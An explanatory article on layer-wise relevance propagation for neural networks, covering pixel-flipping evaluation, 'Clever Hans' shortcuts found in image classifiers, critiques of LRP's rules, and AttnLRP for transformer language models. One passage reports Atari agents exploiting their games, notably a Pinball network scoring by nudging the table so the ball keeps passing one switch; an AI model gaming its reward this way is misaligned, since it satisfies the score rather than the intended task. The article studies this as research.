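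They divided each photograph into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked them by their scores in the heatmap. Starting with the highest, they replaced the pixels in each region with random colours until they had altered 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. They repeated this ten times per image to even out the effect of chance. The measure was the average drop in the score f over all the steps, called the area over the perturbation curve:

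AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)],  k = 0, …, L

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k regions have been changed, and L is the number of steps. If a score of 10 falls to 7, 5 and 4 in three steps, the AOPC is (0 + 3 + 5 + 6)/4 = 3.5. If it falls to 9, 8 and 4, the AOPC is 2.25, although the final score is the same. The researchers averaged the AOPC over 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two scene collections, SUN397 and MIT Places.

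LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule. Deconvolution came second and sensitivity maps last. On SUN397, sensitivity maps did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues suggested that the gradients were less informative there because the network had been trained on MIT Places, so SUN397 pictures lay outside what it had learned. *Analyzing and Validating Neural Networks Predictions* (Binder, Samek and colleagues, 2016), their own overview of this work, confirmed that LRP and deconvolution always beat a random order but gradients did not always do so.

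The group also measured how well the heatmaps compressed, on the reasoning that a good one should highlight the relevant parts and contain little noise. These are the average file sizes in kilobytes, as PNG and JPEG files:

| Images | Sensitivity map | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 183 / 25 | 166 / 20 | 154 / 14 |
| ImageNet | 177 / 22 | 164 / 18 | 154 / 13 |
| MIT Places | 183 / 25 | 167 / 20 | 155 / 14 |

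File size is weak evidence, however, because a heatmap with a single bright dot in the wrong place would compress better still.

The AOPC result is stronger. Samek and colleagues used the LRP settings from the first paper without tuning them, and pointed out that the test does not use the conservation principle. But sensitivity maps describe the effect of tiny changes, while the test makes large ones, and the researchers acknowledged that sensitivity analysis addresses a slightly different problem. They did not include gradient times input, which would have been a closer competitor. The experiment therefore shows that LRP ranked regions better than the size of the gradient did, but not that conservation was the reason.

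The score also depends on the classifier. When the group tracked a network as it trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, AOPC and accuracy rose together. Two attribution methods can therefore be compared fairly only if they are applied to the same network.

The choice of replacement also matters. Using LRP heatmaps on SUN397, the group tried blurring each region, filling it with average colours, and filling it with two kinds of random colours. Blurring and average colours lowered the network's score fairly little, so the group chose random colours, which lowered it much more. But patches of coloured noise don't occur in ordinary photographs, so some of the drop may come from their strangeness and not from the loss of what they cover. The group wrote that an ideal replacement should neither add false structure nor take the image far from natural ones.

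*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) describes pixel flipping as a direct test of an explanation, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses AOPC, a score computed from this kind of test, among other criteria. The outcome still depends on what replaces the original pixels, so *MambaLIFT* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 images with both average colours and blurring. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing tests of this kind often cannot reliably distinguish valid attribution methods from random maps.

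### Boats, horses and a copyright mark

The group's next study used heatmaps to compare two classifiers. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, a paper first released in December 2015, extended LRP to Fisher vector classifiers. These resemble bag-of-words models, but they also record how an image's local features deviate from the typical ones. The other classifier was a deep network that had trained on ImageNet before the researchers adapted it to Pascal VOC. Both had to find 20 kinds of object in the Pascal VOC 2007 test images. The table gives their average precision in per cent, which would be 100 if a classifier ranked every picture containing the object above every picture without it:

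| Category | Fisher vector | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 |
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 |
| Mean of all 20 | 59.99 | 72.12 |

For sheep, the heatmaps were consistent with the large performance gap between the two classifiers. The deep network's relevance followed the animal's outline, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay on the woolly texture and the grass. The two classifiers performed more similarly on boats and horses, but their heatmaps differed just as much.

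The relevance for "boat" lay on the boats for the deep network but on the water below them for the Fisher vector classifier, both in individual pictures and in the average over the category. To measure such differences, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. A high ratio means the classifier relies on context. The measure is rough, because the box around a slanting aeroplane also contains a lot of sky, and it depends on the relevance scores being right.

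In some images, the Fisher vector classifier's relevance for "horse" was concentrated in the bottom left corner, where there was a copyright mark. About one fifth of the horse pictures had such a mark. These pictures came from the same horse-themed website, and no one had noticed the marks in the years the benchmark had been in use.

### Testing the "Clever Hans" effect

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues returned to these findings in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), combining the heatmaps with several checks that don't depend on them. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

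When the researchers edited the mark out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse. The relevance in the corner vanished, and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The deep network's prediction hardly changed. The researchers then placed a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly detected no horse in this picture, but it did detect one after they added the mark. Across the test images, it also found a considerably larger share of the horses in pictures with the mark than in those without it, whereas the mark made little difference to the deep network.

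There is less evidence about boats. The Fisher vector classifier treated a picture of a shipwreck on land as strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane". The deep network still found evidence for "boat" in the outline of the wreck.

The edits show that the classifier relied on the mark, whether or not LRP is reliable. They are also evidence for LRP, because its heatmap had highlighted the mark before anyone suspected it mattered. But the edits tested only one conspicuous patch, not the relevance scores across the whole heatmap, and another attribution method might also have found the mark.

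People had found the mark by looking through heatmaps one by one. To reduce this work, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which shrinks the heatmaps, groups similar ones automatically and shows unusual groups to a person. SpRAy separated the horse pictures into four groups. The Fisher vector classifier used the horse and rider in one group, the hurdles at a riding tournament in another, and the mark in the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures.

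SpRAy also uncovered a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. The network accepts only square images, so the software filled the space around each rectangular photograph by repeating its border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to treat them as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers checked this by changing the filling. Random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score the most, while plain sky-blue strips raised it in pictures without aeroplanes. Strips above and below the photograph had more effect than strips at its sides. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, but it had the same kind of fault that the group had found in the rival model.

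The study also applied LRP to networks that play Atari video games. In Pinball, the relevance disappeared from the flippers during training. Recorded games showed that this happened because the network scored without the flippers, by nudging the virtual table so that the ball kept passing over the same switch. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the researchers followed six networks through training. Relevance built up first on the ball, then on the paddle, and later on the tunnel at the side of the wall, where a player can send the ball to score quickly. Sensitivity maps of the same networks highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself, and never highlighted the tunnel.

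## Objections to LRP, the replies, and its use in language models

Within a year of the 2015 paper, researchers at Stanford showed that in many networks, LRP's basic rule gives the same scores as gradient times input, a method the Berlin group had left out of its early tests. Later critics questioned the justification for LRP's other rules and pointed out that some of the resulting heatmaps hardly changed with the category they were supposed to explain.

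### When LRP equals gradient times input

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, based their argument on a cancellation. Take a single path from the output f through a hidden neuron with activation hⱼ to an input xᵢ. The basic rule multiplies the score by one fraction per step:

f · (hⱼwⱼ / f) · (xᵢwᵢⱼ / hⱼ) = xᵢ · wᵢⱼwⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight from the hidden neuron to the output. Both denominators cancel, which leaves the input times the weights along the path. In a ReLU network, the gradient is the sum of these weight products over all paths whose neurons are active, so adding up the paths gives gradient times input. Paths through a neuron that outputs 0 add nothing in either calculation. In the small network from earlier, the gradient (8, −11) times the input (2, 1) gives 16 and −11, the same scores as the basic rule.

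*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) worked out when this holds. All activation functions must be ReLUs, the denominators must include the biases, and ε must be small enough to ignore. The bias condition matters because, without the bias, the denominator doesn't equal the neuron's activation and so doesn't cancel. For the earlier neuron with a bias of 1, leaving the bias out of the denominator changes the messages from 6 and −4 to 9 and −6.

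For other activation functions, Ancona and colleagues proved that the epsilon rule multiplies each input by a modified gradient. At every neuron, the ratio of output to input, g(z)/z, replaces the slope of the activation function g. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not. For the hyperbolic tangent at z = 2, the slope is 0.07 but the ratio is 0.48, so LRP assigns relevance to a neuron whose output barely responds to small changes in its input.

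The sigmoid and softplus functions cause problems for LRP because they do not give 0 for an input of 0. At z = 0.01, the sigmoid's output is about 0.5, so the ratio of output to input is about 50, although the function's slope never exceeds 0.25. In digit classifiers with these functions, Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule concentrated the scores on a few pixels and failed to produce meaningful maps. They suspected that the ratio's rapid growth near 0 was the cause. The 2015 paper had justified its rules only for functions that give 0 at 0, so these classifiers fall outside the method's intended range.

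The equivalence does not hold for the alpha-beta rule or for the epsilon rule with a large ε. In the small network, both gave scores different from 16 and −11. Where the equivalence does hold, ordinary gradient software gives the same answer, so nobody needs a special propagation procedure.

The basic rule also shares the weaknesses of gradient times input. A ReLU that outputs 0 gets no relevance, even if that 0 is informative. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contained both the GATA and CAGATG patterns. In the sequence they show, gradient times input missed GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its value for a reference input, found both. Ancona and colleagues found that, on a large photograph classifier, the epsilon rule and the other gradient-based methods often got the sign of a pixel's effect wrong, which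 made the maps noisy.

Ancona and colleagues also proved a limit on LRP's aim of giving each pixel its contribution. The methods they studied, including the epsilon rule, predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly. In the small network, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score by 13, and setting x₂ to 0 raises it by 7. These effects add up to a drop of 6, but setting both to 0 lowers the score by 5, so no pair of relevance scores can match all three results.

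### A derivation for the positive-only rule

Five months after the 2015 paper, five of its six authors posted a preprint that tried to give their heuristic rules a theoretical basis. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015), which became a journal article in 2017, applied the Taylor expansion to one neuron at a time instead of the whole network. The expansion needs a root, which is hard to find for a whole network but can be found by hand for a single ReLU neuron.

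With inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the neuron h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) has an activation of 3, which we also use as its relevance. The expansion needs nearby inputs for which the neuron gives 0. Inputs from another ReLU layer cannot be negative, so Montavon and colleagues shrink only the inputs with positive weights, all by the same factor, until the weighted sum reaches 0. In this example, x₁ drops from 2 to 0.5 and x₂ stays at 1. Each input's relevance is its change times its weight, so x₁ gets 1.5 × 2 = 3 and x₂ gets 0. If several inputs have positive weights, they share the relevance in proportion to their contributions (input times weight). This is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, or the positive-only rule for short.

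A different root gives a different rule. The root nearest the input is (0.8, 1.6), which gives x₁ a relevance of 2.4 and x₂ a relevance of 0.6. Montavon and colleagues suggested the nearest root for inputs that can take any value, and a third choice for pixels, whose values have an upper and a lower limit.

They called a heatmap consistent if it conserves the score and contains no negative values, and proved that their rules produce consistent heatmaps for a network with one hidden layer. They also pointed out that this definition is weak, since a map that gives the entire score to the first pixel is consistent too. Banning negative values assumes that the picture contains no evidence against the category. Ancona and colleagues found that removing pixels with negative scores could raise the output, which contradicts this assumption.

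In deeper networks, the derivation also needs the assumption that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, objected that this factor is constant at most within a small region around the input. A ReLU network is linear only within separate regions of its input space, and a first-order expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same region as the input. They proved that working layer by layer does not enlarge this region.

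However, the rules don't guarantee that the roots stay inside the input's patch. Sixt and Landgraf computed the roots for 1,000 inputs to a small random network with three layers. With the gamma rule, a later LRP rule that gives positive weights extra influence, only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, which any root in the same patch must have. For 13.85%, the network's output was the same at the root as at the input, so the root could not explain the output at all. They did not train the network, since one counterexample was enough for their purpose.

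Their more damaging result is that deep Taylor decomposition can justify any heatmap if the roots move with the input and are chosen suitably. If the roots stay fixed while the input moves slightly, the method reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and the root. The theory therefore explains how the positive-only rule follows from a certain root, but it gives no compelling reason to prefer that root, so the choice is still heuristic.

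### Losing track of the category

The positive-only rule has a second problem, which shows up only in deep networks. Imagine layers of two neurons each, in which the first neuron passes 2/3 of its relevance to the first neuron below and 1/3 to the second, while the second neuron does the reverse. If all the relevance starts in the first neuron, it spreads as follows:

| Layers passed | First neuron | Second neuron |
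|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 0.519 | 0.481 |
| 5 | 0.502 | 0.498 |

Starting in the second neuron gives the same numbers in reverse order, so after five layers the starting point makes almost no difference. The total stays at 1 throughout, so conservation does not prevent this loss.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved a general version. The positive-only rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative fractions at each layer. Under mild conditions, the product of many such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The upper layers can then change only the heatmap's overall strength, and software usually removes that difference by rescaling the map for display.

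To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance in an upper layer with random numbers, propagated two such random vectors downwards, and computed their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. They used 200 images for each of three networks: a small one with six layers, VGG-16, and ResNet-50, a deeper network with connections that skip layers. These are the results in the 2015 sign convention:

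| LRP rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Basic | No convergence |
| α = 1, β = 0 | Among the fastest to converge; median similarity above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network |
| α = 2, β = −1 | Converged, with similarity reaching at least 0.99 |
| α = 5, β = −4 | Weaker convergence in VGG-16, considerable in ResNet-50 |
| Basic in the upper dense layers, alpha-beta in the convolutional layers | Upper layers could rescale areas of the VGG-16 map but not change its details; ResNet-50 still converged |

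A negative β therefore does not always prevent the problem. With still larger values, the relevance did not converge, but the maps became noisy. The basic rule avoids the problem because it equals gradient times input. Users have to choose between noisy maps that depend on the category and clean maps that may not depend on it.

Sixt and colleagues also compared heatmaps for different categories in the same unchanged network. For a picture containing a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule gave nearly identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". They suggested that people had missed the fault because standard test pictures usually show a single object. It may be harmless in some applications, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local features can be enough.

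A benchmark from Fraunhofer HHI, CLEVR-XAI, seemed to contradict them. It asks questions about objects in computer-generated scenes, and the positive-only rule had highlighted the right objects particularly well. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network, which answered 93.47% of the questions correctly, and compared 1,000 heatmaps. Asking a different question changed the heatmap, but explaining a wrong answer to the same question did not visibly change it. The question enters this network partway through and influences which image features respond, so a heatmap can reflect the question and mark the right object without explaining why the network chose its answer.

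### The replies

Other researchers had made a related criticism. They proposed randomising a network's weights from the top layer downwards and rejecting any attribution method whose maps stayed similar. Five of the 2015 authors and a colleague replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), which argued that this test favours noise. The usual similarity measure depends on how two maps vary together, so a method that outputs random dots scores very well even though it explains nothing.

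They also argued that a randomised network keeps much of its old behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them can't make the lake affect the output. In ResNet-34, the skip connections carry information past the randomised layer, and the scores for the 1,000 categories after randomisation remained correlated with the scores before it. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, random weights give the less active group the larger contribution only about 3% of the time.

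They compared the randomisation test with a different standard by blurring the 30 regions that each method scored highest in each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Blurring the regions chosen by several LRP variants lowered the prediction much more than blurring those chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients, although LRP did worse in the randomisation test. They concluded that the randomisation test can show whether a method responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass it.

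That conclusion is persuasive, but it doesn't address the simpler experiment with the cat and the dog, because the network stayed intact in that one. Binder and colleagues also combine rules in their examples. For VGG-16 they used the basic rule in the dense layers and the gamma rule in the convolutional layers, so these heatmaps don't justify using the positive-only rule in every layer.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) disagreed with both sides, arguing that discarding negative terms makes a heatmap resemble the input. A ReLU neuron is active only if its weights point broadly in the same direction as its input. Adding up the active neurons' weights, each multiplied by a positive factor, therefore gives something close to the input. They proved that the result approximates the original picture for one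 wide hidden layer with suitably random weights. Training weakens the resemblance because the upper layers stop responding to the background, leaving edges of the object.

They tested this account against its rivals on VGG-16. To challenge the convergence result, they deleted most of the upper weights instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25% of the input neurons in a dense layer, and the heatmaps lost much of their content. Such drastic deletion may well produce matrices with empty or non-overlapping columns, some of which the theorem excludes, and this weakens the evidence against it. To challenge Binder and colleagues, they propagated relevance from only the strongest or only the weakest tenth of the active neurons. Both gave the same map when propagation began in the upper layers. This counts against the importance of strong activations, but it would also follow from convergence.

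If Zheng and colleagues are right, positive-only heatmaps show which information in the picture the network uses, and their values are not scores for individual pixels. This would explain why such maps do well in pixel-flipping tests, since pixels that feed many active neurons matter to almost any decision. It would also mean giving up the 2015 paper's claim that each value is a contribution to one particular score.

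### From image classifiers to language models

LRP has spread to new kinds of network despite the debate. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) traces its extension from convolutional networks to recurrent networks in 2017, transformers in 2022, and state space models (another design for processing sequences) in 2024.

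Language models such as GPT-2 and Llama are transformers, networks that represent each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers. In an attention layer, each token receives information from other tokens as a weighted sum of their "value" vectors. The network computes these weights anew for each text. It compares "query" and "key" vectors, then applies a softmax, a function that turns the results into positive fractions that add up to 1. Normalisation layers rescale each token's numbers to a standard size.

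Gradient times input does not conserve relevance in attention or normalisation layers. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the text. If they are 3 and 4, the product is 12, and gradient times input assigns 12 to each, so the total is 24, twice the output. In normalisation, the total is 0 because scaling all the inputs together does not change the output. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length of 5 gives 0.6 as the first output, and gradient times input assigns 0.384 to the first number and −0.384 to the second.

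The 2022 version of LRP treats the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants. Both steps then become ordinary weighted sums, and relevance is conserved apart from the biases. In the example, the first number gets the whole 0.6. Because no relevance flows through the queries and keys, the explanation covers what information a token collected, but not why the network gave that information so much weight.

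AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the normalising factor constant but lets relevance reach the queries and keys. It splits the relevance of a product equally between the two factors, so a relevance of 12 becomes 6 for each. The attention weights therefore receive relevance, which AttnLRP passes back through the softmax with gradient times input. This step does not conserve total relevance. Arras and colleagues defend it by comparing the softmax to a neuron with a bias, because two inputs of 0 give outputs of 0.5 each, which the inputs do not account for.

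The same group compared the methods on about 29,000 sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The score to explain was the difference between the model's outputs for the two forms, and a good explanation was supposed to highlight the verb's subject. They included ALTI-Logit, a rival method that also divides the output among tokens but does not trace it back through the feed-forward layers between the attention layers. The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject, in per cent:

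| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7 | 69.0 |
| Size of the gradient | 77.5 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

Gradient times input did no better than chance on GPT-2 small, so its old equivalence with LRP matters little in transformers, where LRP's special treatment of attention and normalisation makes a large difference. Nevertheless, LRP now runs on gradient software. Arras and colleagues altered a few layers so that their outputs stayed the same but gradient times input gave the LRP or AttnLRP scores. AttnLRP ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast this way as it did in its original software.

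On BERT and Llama, AttnLRP did better than the version that conserves relevance more strictly, so its users give up some conservation for better results in such tests. But the ranking was different on GPT-2, including the larger GPT-2 XL, where ALTI-Logit found the subject most often and AttnLRP came third. Arras and colleagues could not explain why. Their test also assumes that a model that picks the right verb uses the subject to do so. A model might instead rely on another word that happens to agree with the verb, and a faithful explanation would then lose points for highlighting that word. Bach and colleagues had rejected object outlines as a test of heatmaps for much the same reason.
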